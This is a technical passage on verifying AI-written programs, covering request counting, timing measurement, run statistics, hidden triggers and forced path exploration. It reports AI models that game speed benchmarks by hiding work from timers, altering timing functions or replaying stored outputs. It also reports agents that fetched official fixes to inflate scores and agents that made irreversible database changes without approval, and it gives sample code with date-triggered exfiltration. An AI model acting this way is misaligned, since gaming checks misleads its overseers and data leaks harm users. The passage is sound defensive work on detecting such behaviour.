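Tests written by AI models often don't check how many times a program makes a call. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compares AI-written tests with reference versions and describes some that check a call's arguments but not the number of calls. When coding agents wrote the tests, faults in checks on calls were the most common kind, and often the check was missing.

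The verifier should count requests at the server rather than connections, because one connection can carry several requests, and a program may try several addresses for the same host before it sends anything. The count is final only when every process the program started has ended.

The stand-in can test how a program handles a lost reply by accepting the first request in full and then closing the connection without answering. If the same request arrives again, the program has retried. Whether the retry is a fault depends on the service. Some services let the program attach a unique identifier to each operation and ignore a second request with the same identifier. A stand-in for such a service has to do the same, and the specification should limit the number of distinct operations.

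### The report program's requests

The network part of that specification requires one POST request to the right host and path, with a body that matches the report. The verifier can check it like this:

```python
assert len(server.requests) == 1
r = server.requests[0]
assert (r.method, r.host, r.path) == ("POST", "reports.test", "/upload")
assert r.body == report_before_run
assert REPORT_MARKER in r.body
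assert unexpected_lookups == [] and unexpected_connections == []
```

The marker line catches mistakes by the verifier, such as loading the wrong file as `report_before_run`. If the fixture is correct, the byte-for-byte comparison above it makes the marker line redundant. The last line uses records from the whole sandbox because the server at `reports.test` can't record requests to other hosts.

Three faulty versions show what each line contributes. In all of them, the deletion of the temporary copy follows as before.

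```python
url = "http://reports.test/upload"

# D: sends the report twice
urllib.request.urlopen(url, data=data, timeout=1)
urllib.request.urlopen(url, data=data, timeout=1)

# E: compresses the body
urllib.request.urlopen(url, data=gzip.compress(data), timeout=1)

# F: also sends the report to a second host
urllib.request.urlopen(url, data=data, timeout=1)
urllib.request.urlopen("http://archive.test/upload", data=data, timeout=1)
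```

| Version | No network | Stand-in for `reports.test` only | Proxy that answers for every host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One failed lookup, then an error | One matching request | One matching request |
| D | One failed lookup, then an error | Two matching requests | Two matching requests |
| E | One failed lookup, then an error | One request with a different body | One request with a different body |
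| F | One failed lookup, then an error | One matching request, then a failed lookup of `archive.test` | One matching request to each host |

Without a network, all four programs behave identically, so the verifier can't distinguish the correct one from the others. Version D passes every check except the count.

Version E fails the byte-for-byte comparison, as the specification requires. A user who would accept a compressed report needs a looser condition that has the verifier decompress the body before comparing it. The marker search also fails on the compressed body, so a verifier that relies on it to find leaks should also search a decompressed copy of every body.

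Version F would pass if the verifier checked only the server's log, which contains exactly one correct request. If only `reports.test` has a stand-in, the verifier can detect the forbidden lookup, but the error stops the program before it sends the second copy or deletes the temporary file. The proxy records the second request in full, including the marker, so the verifier can report what the program would have sent and where.

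### What traffic checks can miss

A test certificate authority removes only the connection's encryption, so content that the program encrypted or encoded itself stays unreadable. An exact condition on the request body, like the one for the report, avoids this problem, but many legitimate requests can't have one. For example, the verifier doesn't know in advance what a program should send to a search service.

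A program can also use a permitted service for an unintended purpose. In *Avalon-M1*, agents had to repair faults in public software projects, and the researchers had removed the official fixes from the sandbox's copies. In one audit, the agents fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Blocking GitHub wouldn't have been enough, because public package registries also distribute later versions of the same projects. The researchers therefore put rules that block each task's own code ahead of the rules that allow a registry. *Tracekit Box* points out that a permitted host that fetches things on request may also pass data on to others.

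A program can also leak information through the timing, number or order of its requests. The verifier can check for this by running the program repeatedly with the same report but different contents in `customers.csv`, which the program has no reason to use. If the pattern of requests changes consistently with that file, the program is leaking information from it. Small timing differences are hard to distinguish from normal variation between runs.

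## Checking latency and resource use

Every program takes time to run, even one that changes no files and sends no network traffic. A verifier therefore has to decide how much time is too much, whereas an unrequested file breaks the specification just by existing. The verifier has to base that decision on a measurement that varies between runs and machines, even when the program and its input stay the same.

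Timings of the same program can vary widely. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of code written by 13 language models. The researchers had planned to use timings from LeetCode, a website that runs and grades solutions to programming exercises, and submitted each program to it five times. Among the 1,268 programs that passed every time, the slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and in the worst case 8.5 times. Peak memory readings never differed by more than 7%. The researchers then built their own timing system and found that correct programs also differ in speed. On the LeetCode problems, solutions from the slowest model took on average 1.6 times as long as those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall. One unusually fast or slow LeetCode reading could have hidden a difference that large.

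### Four ways to measure time

Wall-clock time is the time between a program's start and end, including any waiting. Processor time counts only the time the program spends running on a processor core, added up over all cores. An instruction count is the number of machine instructions the program executes, which most processors can record in hardware. A simulator such as gem5 imitates a processor and its memory in software and calculates how long the program would take on the simulated machine.

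A program that sleeps and one that computes can take equally long and still look very different on the other measures.

| Measure | Program that sleeps for 3 seconds | Program that computes for 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | About 3 s | About 3 s, or more if other programs compete for the processor |
| Processor time | Close to zero | About 3 s |
| Instruction count | Only what it takes to start and stop | Billions |
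| Simulated time | About 3 s if the simulator models the whole machine, close to zero if it models only the program's own instructions | A repeatable figure that depends on the simulated processor |

Instruction counts vary much less between runs than wall-clock times, which can change with how the operating system schedules other work. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) therefore uses instruction counts as a training reward. But two programs with equal counts can run at different speeds, because an instruction that has to fetch data from main memory can take a hundred times as long as an addition. Cloud virtual machines also often hide the hardware counters. Simulation accounts for memory delays and gives repeatable results, but it can be thousands of times slower than real execution, and its results hold only for the machine it models.

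The report program's 2-second limit is on how long somebody waits, so the verifier has to measure wall-clock time. Processor time helps explain the result. If a run takes 1.9 seconds and uses 0.1 seconds of processor time, the program is mostly waiting, probably for the server. If it uses 1.8 seconds of processor time, the program is mostly computing, even though sending a 1,830-byte file requires almost no computation.

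### Comparing a candidate with a baseline

Many timing checks compare the generated program (the candidate) with an existing program that does the same job (the baseline). The comparison is fair only if both run under the same conditions.

Reliable measurement starts with the hardware. Rua and colleagues run one job at a time on machines that do nothing else. They add a second machine only if it has the same hardware and operating system, and if a calibration program's median time and energy use there are within 5% of the original figures. Processors also change their clock speed as they heat up or become busy. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) tests programs for GPUs (processors that do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel) and locks the clock at 1,500 MHz. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write faster GPU programs, gives each test its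 own GPU. Sharing a GPU made the timings much less stable, even when it seemed lightly loaded.

The first run of a program is often slow, because the computer has to read its files from disk and some languages compile code while it runs. Rua and colleagues therefore call each LeetCode function repeatedly for 30% of a 1.5-second time budget before they start measuring. Tripling the budget changed the measured time by a median of only 0.8%, although the figure for C# was 3.1%.

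Warming up can also remove delays the user cares about from the measurement. The user starts the report program from scratch, so start-up time is part of the wait. For whole programs, Rua and colleagues discard one run, which loads the files into memory, and then start a new process for each measured run. If the user runs the program only once a month, its files won't already be in memory, so the verifier should clear them before every run.

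The verifier should also interleave runs of the two programs. If it ran the baseline 30 times and then the candidate 30 times, a machine that gradually slowed down would make the candidate look worse. Li and colleagues run both programs in every round, in random order, for 30 minutes per candidate. They divide the resulting speed ratios into seven groups, discard the measurement if the group averages vary too much, and otherwise take the median of those averages. Few verifiers can spend half an hour on each program, but randomizing the order adds no running time.

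The best way to summarize run times depends on the question. Suppose a program takes 0.1 seconds in 90% of runs and 5 seconds in the rest. Its median is 0.1 seconds, its mean is 0.59 seconds, and its 95th percentile, the time that 95% of runs don't exceed, is 5 seconds. The median is useful for comparing two programs because a few disturbed runs hardly affect it. To check a time limit, the verifier needs a high percentile, because the slow runs are the ones that could exceed the limit.

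A statistical test then shows whether the difference could be due to chance. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks, each with a standard solution and a supposedly faster candidate. They ran both 30 times and applied the Mann-Whitney test, which is based on how often a run of one program is faster than a run of the other. Thirty runs of each program give 900 pairs to compare. If the candidate is faster in 600 pairs and slower in 300, the effect size is (600 − 300)/900, or 0.33. Le and colleagues class this as medium, and values from 0.474 as large.

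Only 94 of the 1,538 supposedly faster solutions, or 6.1%, were significantly faster. The test used a 5% cut-off, so chance alone would produce about 77 such results if every pair were equally fast. But 92 of the 94 had a large effect size, which chance seldom produces, so most of the speedups are probably real. Two of the four benchmarks had originally timed each program only once. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that speed up existing software, also relies on single runs and describes its figures from them as only indicative.

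Le and colleagues then examined 308 of the tasks without a significant difference. In 99, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those the two programs were identical. The other 209 contained a potential improvement, but the test inputs didn't reveal it. In one task, the standard solution's work grows with the cube of the list's length and the improved solution's with the square, but the longest list in the tests had six numbers. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by dropping training tasks whose baseline takes less than a millisecond, because noise and the time needed to start the GPU program would dominate the timing.

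A non-significant difference in running time doesn't show that a candidate is as fast as the baseline, because the verifier may have used too few runs or too small an input to detect a slowdown. If the specification allows the candidate to be at most 10% slower, the verifier should calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of the candidate's time to the baseline's and accept only if the whole interval lies below 1.1.

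### Fixed and relative limits

The report program's 2-second limit is fixed, as are MalTool's thresholds of 60 seconds and 90% processor use. A fixed limit can be based directly on the user's needs, but the same program may meet it on a fast machine and miss it on a slow one. The specification should therefore name the hardware, or the verifier should run the program on a machine no faster than the user's.

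A relative time limit adjusts to the machine's speed. If the baseline takes 0.4 seconds and the candidate may take 1.5 times as long, the limit is 0.6 seconds. On a machine half as fast, the limit is 1.2 seconds. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) sets its time limits as a multiple of the baseline's time, but adds a fixed minimum and maximum. The minimum keeps a very short program from failing because of a few milliseconds of noise, and the maximum prevents a slow baseline from allowing the candidate to run for hours.

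In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a much tighter relative limit. Their 31 tasks come from real changes to software for training and running AI models. They insert each generated GPU program into the original software and divide the old response time by the new one. The result must be at least 0.98, so the new version may be about 2% slower. They average three runs, and the measurements vary by about 1%, so the allowance is roughly twice the normal variation.

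The five models tested, which newer ones have since replaced, passed all unit tests on 43% of tasks. They met every requirement, including speed and the accuracy of the AI model that used the code, on only 19%. One generated program always ran a calculation that the original skipped when the relevant option was off. Its output could still be correct, and only a timing check would reveal the wasted work.

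A program can meet a relative limit and still be slow if the baseline is slow. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time the hardware allows for each task. They divide the number of arithmetic operations by the GPU's peak speed, divide the amount of data by its peak transfer rate, and take the larger result. Some programs were ten times faster than the reference version but still more than ten times slower than this minimum. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) remeasured generated GPU programs after letting the baseline use a faster number format, to avoid comparing them with a needlessly slow baseline.

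A baseline is useful even with a fixed limit. The verifier can run a hand-checked version of the report program between the candidate's runs. If that version normally takes 0.1 seconds and suddenly takes 1.8, something is wrong with the machine, and the verifier should repeat the affected runs. It must base this decision only on the hand-checked program's times, because discarding runs for the candidate's slowness would remove evidence that the candidate is slow.

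### The 2-second limit

The verifier can time the report program from outside with a loop like this:

```python
times = []
for _ in range(59):
    sandbox.reset()
    start = time.monotonic()
    sandbox.run("send_report.py", kill_after=10)   # waits for every process
    times.append(time.monotonic() - start)
    assert effects_are_correct()
assert max(times) <= 2.0
```

`time.monotonic()` reads a clock that doesn't jump when the computer corrects its date and time. The measurement starts once the sandbox is ready, because the time limit in the specification starts at the program's launch. The loop also checks the files and requests after every run, since a program that crashes immediately would meet the time limit. Stopping a run after 10 seconds instead of 2 lets the verifier record whether the program was slightly late or stuck.

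The number 59 comes from a short calculation. Suppose that 5% of all runs exceed the limit. Each run then has a 95% chance of meeting it, and if the runs are independent, the chance that all 59 do so is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049.

If more than 5% of runs exceed the limit, the chance that all 59 finish in time is even smaller. When all 59 do, the verifier can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs meet the limit. With 58 runs, the chance could be as high as 5.1%, just too high for that claim. By the same reasoning, if the slowest of the 59 runs took 0.4 seconds, the verifier can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs take no longer than that.

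Passing 59 runs doesn't establish that every run meets the limit, which the specification requires. A program that exceeds the limit in 1% of runs has about a 55% chance of passing all 59. To support a claim that 99% of runs meet the limit, the verifier needs 299 clean runs.

The rule can also reject good programs. If a brief disturbance on the machine makes one run in a thousand late, a good program has about a 6% chance of failing at least one of 59 runs. To allow for this, the verifier can make 93 runs and accept at most one late run, which supports the same claim about 95% of runs. It must choose this rule in advance, because starting with 59 runs and adding more whenever one was late would give slow programs extra chances to pass.

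The calculation assumes independent runs. Fifty-nine runs in one quiet minute share the same conditions and may be a poor guide to performance on a busy afternoon, so it is better to spread them out. The result also applies only to the inputs and fixture used, and for the report program the server's speed matters most. A stand-in server on the same machine may reply within a millisecond, while the real service takes half a second, so the verifier can add a realistic delay to the stand-in's replies.

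Setting `timeout=1` doesn't guarantee that the program finishes in time, because Python applies this limit separately to each wait for the network. If the server sent its reply in small pieces 0.9 seconds apart, the program could keep waiting well beyond 2 seconds. The specification assumes that the server answers normally, and for a timing check it should state how quickly a normal answer arrives.

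### Memory and processor limits

Peak memory is easier to check because it varies less. Rua and colleagues read the maximum that the operating system records for each process. This figure includes the memory used by the language runtime, so a Python program uses several megabytes before it does anything.

If a program starts other processes, the verifier has to count their resource use too. Linux control groups, which container software already uses, add up the memory and processor time of all processes in a group. Dividing the processor time by the wall-clock time gives the average number of cores in use. The average can hide short bursts, so checking a rule about heavy use over 5 seconds requires regular readings during the run.

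Control groups can also enforce limits, which protects the host but can change the result. If the verifier limits a program to half a core, a calculation that needs 1.5 seconds of processor time takes about 3 seconds, so the program fails the 2-second limit because of the verifier's setting. If the program reaches a memory limit, Linux may kill it. The group's counters record this, so the verifier can tell it from an ordinary crash.

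### How programs have gamed timing checks

When a benchmark or a training system rewards speed, a model can score well by distorting the time measurement instead of writing faster code. Most of the evidence for this comes from GPU programs, where the main program queues work for the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. A badly placed timer may therefore stop before the work is done.

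In an early report of this, Li and colleagues found that their model had learned to put work in extra queues that the benchmark's timer didn't measure. In their first version, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) did this, which made the overall speedup appear to be 18 times, although the computation was no faster. They changed the timer to wait for all the queues. The final model's average speedup was 3.12 times, with a median of 1.42.

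Lin and colleagues, who work at the GPU maker NVIDIA, found several such methods when they had AI agents optimise the programs in their benchmark. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common methods were these:

| What the program did | Share of all submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with lower precision than the task required | 6.4% | Stricter limits on errors in the output |
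| Altered the timing functions | 3.3% | Timing from outside the program's process |
| Hid work from the timer | 2.5% | Waiting for all work to finish before stopping the clock |
| Replayed a stored output | 1.6% | Fresh inputs, and output checks on the timed runs |

These are only the cases that the run-time checks and a language model reading the code detected, so the true share may be higher. This share also can't be compared directly with the earlier 32.8%, which is based on one program per task rather than all attempts.

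**Altered timers.** A program that shares a process with the timer can replace the timing functions. Lin and colleagues check that the important functions are still at the same memory addresses after the run. Huang and colleagues put the timer in a separate client process, which sends a request to the complete AI system and measures the time until the response arrives. This protects the timer only if the program has no permission to interfere with the client process, so a verifier should keep its clock outside the sandbox, as the loop for the report program does.

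The external client also catches hidden work, because the system needs the result before it can respond, so unfinished work makes the response late or wrong. Lin and colleagues forbid additional GPU queues, which is simpler but excludes some legitimate programs. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) also restrict them in *CANN Bench*, a benchmark of programs for Huawei's AI processors, because they don't yet trust the available software to show all the queues reliably. For the report program, applying the limit to every process detects work left running in the background.

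**Stored outputs.** Some programs compute the right answer during the correctness check, store it, and return the stored copy while the timer runs. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) shows that checking the output of every timed run isn't enough if the runs share an input, so each run needs a fresh one. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs to new memory addresses before every timed run, so that programs can't recognise an input by its address. They also test correctness several times on random inputs. Gao and colleagues offer a second correctness trial with fresh inputs, but their standard procedure doesn't use it. They rely partly on 80 hidden test cases per task, in addition to the 20 public ones. For the report program, resetting the sandbox removes anything stored in an earlier run, and changing the report's contents each time exposes a program that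 always sends the same text.

A generated program can also affect the baseline's running time. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), some generated programs change numerical settings that apply to the whole process, including the baseline. The test system described in the paper records these settings and restores them before timing the baseline.

Implausibly good results need a separate check. Both Lin and colleagues and Gao and colleagues review any program that appears to beat the hardware's theoretical minimum, since either the calculation of the minimum or the measurement must be wrong. Li and colleagues repeat the test on another GPU if a program seems more than three times as fast as the baseline, or more than twice as fast as the previous best. They accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches a disturbance on one GPU,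 but a program that makes the timer read too low will probably do so on both.

### Separate timed and traced runs

Monitoring slows a program down. If the limit is 2 seconds, a program needs 1.95 seconds and monitoring adds 4%, the measured time is 2.03 seconds and the verifier wrongly rejects the program. Strace can add far more. Subtracting a typical overhead doesn't solve the problem, because strace's overhead depends on how many system calls the program makes.

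The better remedy is to time the program in some runs and trace it in others. Rua and colleagues similarly measure memory in a separate pass so that doing so can't disturb the time and energy readings. For the report program, the verifier can do its 59 timed runs without strace, then trace several more runs with a longer time limit.

Because the traced and timed runs are separate, a program that detects strace could behave well only in the traced runs. The verifier can reduce this risk by keeping every check that doesn't slow the program down. It can compare the files after timing ends, and the stand-in server records requests in every run. The timed runs then lack only the system-call record, so a scratch file that the program creates and deletes could still go undetected. Lightweight kernel probes might catch it, and the verifier can measure how much they slow the program by timing it with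 and without them, in random order.

The sandbox also affects the timing. gVisor slows down file reads and new connections, so a program may be faster on the user's machine than in the verifier. If a program narrowly misses the limit under gVisor, the verifier can time it again in a microVM whose speed is closer to that of the user's machine. It shouldn't run the program without a sandbox to get a cleaner measurement, because a timed run can do as much damage as any other.

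## Choosing inputs and the number of runs

The reasoning that led to 59 timed runs of the report program applies to any effect that occurs in only some runs. Suppose a program makes an unwanted request with probability p each time it runs. One run misses the request with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance that k runs all miss it is

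(1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.16, a single run misses the request 84% of the time, and two runs both miss it 71% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing the request at least once requires (1 − p)ᵏ ≤ 0.05, so the number of runs, k, must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). That is 18 runs for p = 0.16 and 299 for p = 0.01.

| Probability of the effect per run | Chance that one run misses it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 99% chance |
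|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 0.16 | 84% | 18 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small p, the values in the 95% column are close to 3/p, so an effect that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to find.

### The bound after n clean runs

In practice, nobody knows beforehand the probability p that a run will show the effect, but a tester can use n clean runs to estimate how large p could still be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, this is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had reported operations without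 a single death or complication.

Eypasch and colleagues give the rule of three for n above 30. For very small n it is too pessimistic. After five clean runs, it puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 60%, while the exact limit is 45.1%. Both limits are too high to justify trusting code after five clean runs.

The limit of 3/n means that if p were higher, n runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p is below 3/n with 95% probability, because a probability for p requires an assumption about how likely each value was before testing. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) derives formulas that combine such an assumption with the test results and information about the inputs. In the simplest case, if every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely before testing, the chance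 that the next run fails after n runs without a failure is 1/(n + 2).

The limit also depends on where the inputs came from. If the verifier draws them from the reports a company normally sends, 3/n limits how often the program misbehaves in normal use. It gives no protection against somebody who knows which input triggers the unwanted behaviour and deliberately sends it.

### AgentRelBench

Khurdi's AgentRelBench study, published in August 2026, mainly tested whether agents that damage databases do so every time. The benchmark has 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-support systems. Nine models made 2,128 runs, mostly 8 or 16 per model on each task. A run counted as damaging if the database diff showed an irreversible change outside the task's scope, including one made without the required approval.

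No model did damage on every run of a task, and the highest count was 12 of 16 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study and since replaced by newer ones, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and four runs in a row would all be clean slightly more than half the time.

Khurdi then asked how often a single run would miss the problem in a pair known to do damage. For the four models used while designing the tasks (the development pool), the average miss rate over 13 such pairs was 80%. For three further models, held out to confirm the result, it was 57.5%. But only five pairs from the held-out models had done damage, and Khurdi's plan, fixed before data collection, required at least eight, so the second figure is underpowered and doesn't confirm the first.

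The 80% is probably too low for all pairs capable of damage, because the average included only pairs that did damage at least once in eight runs. A pair that does damage in 1% of runs had only about an 8% chance of being included. Counts this small are also unstable. One model did damage in 3 of 8 runs of a task during the pilot, and in 1 of 16 when Khurdi tested the same pair again. The tasks were designed to make damage frequent but not certain, so the study can't show how common damage is in ordinary work.

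These results are about agents and only partly apply to a finished program. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so an agent can act differently each time it gets the same instruction. In a generated program, those random choices were made when the model wrote the code. Given the same input, files, clock and network replies, the program will normally do the same thing on every run, so 18 runs on one fixture count as one observation.

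Some programs vary between runs even when their inputs stay the same, because they draw random numbers or the timing of their threads changes. Python, for example, can change the order of a set of strings from one process to the next, so a program that deletes "the first" file in a set may delete a different one each time. Repeating the run helps with these programs, as long as the verifier doesn't fix the random seed. For other programs, the verifier has to vary the inputs. If each run gets a new report and a new date drawn at random, p becomes the share of report and date combinations that cause the unwanted effect, and the formula applies again.

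The benchmark's lesson applies more directly to the model that writes the programs. If 16% of the programs it writes for a given request contain an unwanted upload, one clean program is weak evidence that the next one will be clean.

### Triggers that repetition misses

A trigger is a condition on input, time or environment that changes how a program behaves. Four more faulty versions of the report program each contain a trigger. The function `archive` uploads a file to `archive.test`.

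```python
# G: in December, also archives the customer list
if datetime.date.today().month == 12:
    archive("/work/customers.csv")

# H: does so when the report's checksum has one particular value
if zlib.crc32(data) == 0x7A31C09E:
    archive("/work/customers.csv")

# I: tidies up when the directory gets full
if len(os.listdir("/work")) > 100:
    os.remove("/work/customers.csv")

# J: sends the report to a different server in December
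host = {12: "archive.test"}.get(datetime.date.today().month, "reports.test")
```

All of this can happen without a hostile author. A model could easily add a year-end archive or cleanup step because many programs in its training data have one.

As with the December condition in the invoice example, 299 runs of version G on an October afternoon never show the upload. The runs aren't independent, because they all share the condition that determines whether the upload happens. For version H, random reports are independent trials, but only one of about 4.3 billion possible checksums triggers the upload. A million random reports have about a 0.02% chance of triggering it. A 95% chance would take about 13 billion runs, or about 41 years at ten runs a second.

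Runs can also be partly dependent. Suppose a program misbehaves whenever a server it uses is overloaded, which happens on 16% of days. Eighteen runs on one day have an 84% chance of missing the fault, the same as one run. If the runs are spread over 18 unrelated days, the chance falls to about 4%.

Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons to expect failures to cluster in real software. Inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so a system that meets one tends to meet several. A failed run may also corrupt the program's stored state and make the next failure more likely, although resetting the sandbox prevents that. They then calculate how much confidence a test record justifies if the tester has some doubt that the runs are independent. In some of their scenarios, a record without failures justifies less confidence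 than one with a few, because a program with strongly clustered failures can also produce a long unbroken series of successes, whereas isolated failures between successes are evidence against clustering.

### Varying the conditions

When a condition has few possible values, trying each one is better than drawing at random. With random dates, the verifier needs 34 runs for a 95% chance of testing a date in December, while 12 runs, one for each month, are certain to include one. For a trigger on a single day of the year, the same 95% chance takes 1,092 random runs, while 365 runs, one for each day, are certain to include it.

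A virtual machine is convenient for running the code on different dates, because the verifier can set the whole machine's clock instead of intercepting each way a program might read the date. Every other source of dates has to agree with that clock, including the dates that web servers put in their replies. Test certificates also have to be valid on the simulated date, and one issued this week isn't valid in a run set to last year. The verifier can also vary the time zone, the language settings, the user name, the number of files in `/work` and the size of the report, including a report with no rows.

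The number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve months, five directory sizes, four time zones and ten kinds of report make 2,400 runs, even without varying the network. A common compromise is to choose runs so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. This takes far fewer runs but can miss a trigger that needs three conditions at once.

A program may also act only after a delay. Mehedi and colleagues record each package for 120 seconds, during and just after installation, but a package can wait longer than any observation period. Moving the clock forward helps if the program waits for a date, but may not if it counts elapsed time on a separate clock.

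If a program behaves differently when something is observing it, more runs under the same monitoring can't reveal the difference.

### Coverage, fuzzing and symbolic execution

A coverage tool records which lines and branches of a program have run. It doesn't make the remaining code run, but it shows which code hasn't been tested. After a normal October run of versions G, H and I, the tool would list one unexecuted line in each, which a person could read in a few seconds. A verifier can then report "no forbidden effects, 94% of branches executed" instead of "no forbidden effects", and can hold back any program whose unexecuted lines contain a network call or a deletion.

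High coverage doesn't prove good behaviour. Version J has no branches because it looks up the server in a data table. A run in October therefore gives 100% coverage, but in December the report still goes to the wrong server. Unexecuted lines aren't proof of bad behaviour either, because in non-malicious programs most of them handle errors that didn't occur. The verifier can run many of these lines by causing the errors, for example with a full disk, a missing file or a server that refuses the request.

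Fuzzing searches for inputs automatically. A typical fuzzer starts with a few valid reports, makes small random changes, and keeps any changed report that reaches a new branch, so later changes build on earlier progress. This works well when a condition can be met step by step. For example, if a program compares the report's first four bytes with a fixed value one at a time, the fuzzer can find each byte separately, in about a thousand tries instead of billions. This doesn't help with version H, because a report whose checksum is almost right takes the same branch as one whose checksum is completely wrong. Fuzzers also usually vary only the input, so they wouldn't find version G unless the verifier made the date part of the input. Each try also has real effects, so the sandbox has to be reset between tries.

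Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown x, collects the conditions along each path through the program, and solves for x. If one branch requires 3x + 1 = 100, a solver returns x = 33, and the verifier can run the program with that value to confirm the effect. The solver might also handle version H, because this kind of checksum has a simple mathematical structure. It would almost certainly fail if the checksum were replaced with a cryptographic hash. The number of paths is another obstacle, since thirty independent yes-or-no branches in a row give more than a billion paths, and loops add more. The tool also needs a description of every library function and system call the program uses, and errors in those descriptions lead to wrong answers.

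### Forced path exploration

Another approach is to take a branch without satisfying its condition. *PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds this into Python's own interpreter, mainly to find malicious packages. When a program reaches a condition, PyFEX splits the running process in two. One copy continues as usual and the other takes the opposite branch. If version G ran in October, the second copy would enter the December branch and attempt the upload.

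A program forced down the wrong branch often crashes because something it needs doesn't exist. PyFEX catches the error and supplies a synthetic object, a stand-in value that accepts any operation and records its own history. If the program fails to read a password file and then sends the synthetic object in place of the password, the trace shows that the data in the request came from the attempted read. Synthetic objects also let a program keep running when a server it contacts no longer exists, a common problem with old malware. When Wang and colleagues checked the control servers named in their traces, only 29 were still reachable.

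To limit the number of processes, PyFEX merges the copies where the two branches rejoin and keeps the records of both. Without merging, three successive choices between Windows, macOS and Linux would produce 27 paths. In the tests, merging reduced the average number of processes per package from an estimated 955 to 44. The estimate excluded 73 packages that exceeded 100,000 processes. Finally, PyFEX calls every function that nothing else has called, passing synthetic objects as arguments where necessary. This increased the number of executed statements by 47% and accounted for most of the extra coverage. In packages that used evasion, forcing branches added about 20 statements each. Anyone building a verifier should probably start by calling the uncalled functions.

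Wang and colleagues compared PyFEX with package-analysis, the OpenSSF sandbox, on 2,961 malicious packages and an equal number of popular harmless ones. A language model read each tool's output and classified the package. Precision is the share of flagged packages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious packages that the system flagged.

| Evidence given to the language model | Model | Precision | Recall |
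|---|---|---|---|
| PyFEX traces | GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Package-analysis, run-time records only | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| Package-analysis, run-time records and static features | GPT-5 | 93.6% | 83.8% |

The researchers attribute the poor middle result to evasion, since 59% of the malicious samples check their surroundings or hide their code in functions that installation doesn't call. Evasion explains missed malware but not the precision of 50%, which on a balanced set means that the model flagged harmless packages as often as malicious ones. The run-time records, in the form GPT-5 received them, apparently didn't help it tell the two apart, though better prompting or filtering might have changed that.

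The data may also favour PyFEX a little. The researchers reviewed their detector's mistakes on the original collection and removed 112 packages as wrongly labelled. The collection's maintainers agreed with the corrections, but nobody reviewed the other tools' mistakes in the same way. A 90-day trial on new packages avoids this problem. The detector flagged 222 packages uploaded to PyPI, and manual checks confirmed that 212 were malicious and previously unknown.

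PyFEX has limits too. It can't decrypt hidden code if the key is on a server that is no longer online. It doesn't follow branches inside compiled extensions written in C, and it exits any loop after 200 iterations. It would also miss version J, which has no branch to force.

A more basic problem is that a forced run may take a path that no real run could take. For example, a program might delete all its records if an amount is both below 0 and above 100. No input can satisfy that condition, yet a forced run will show the deletion. An observed effect is normally strong evidence that a program can produce it, but this no longer holds once a branch is forced. Two of the false alarms in the PyPI trial had a related cause. Security-testing tools contained dangerous sample code that nothing would otherwise have called, and PyFEX ran it.

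A verifier should therefore treat a forced effect as a lead and try to reproduce it in a normal run. For version G, that means setting the clock to December and running the program again.

| Version | Many runs in October | Coverage | Varied conditions | Forced paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: upload in December | Missed | Unexecuted line | Found by one run per month | Shows the upload |
| H: upload at one checksum | Almost certainly missed | Unexecuted line | Almost certainly missed | Shows the upload |
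| I: deletion in a full directory | Missed | Unexecuted line | Found if one fixture has over 100 files | Shows the deletion |
| J: other server in December | Missed | Nothing to report | Found by one run per month | Missed |

### What a monitor can decide

Some requirements are out of reach however well the verifier chooses its inputs. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which ones for mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor sees one run, and only the part that has already happened. He concluded that a rule it can enforce must meet three conditions:

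- The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A monitor for this rule needs just two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and stops the program if it tries to send anything in the second state. The report program's ban on other network traffic and its "at most one delivery" rule are also safety properties.

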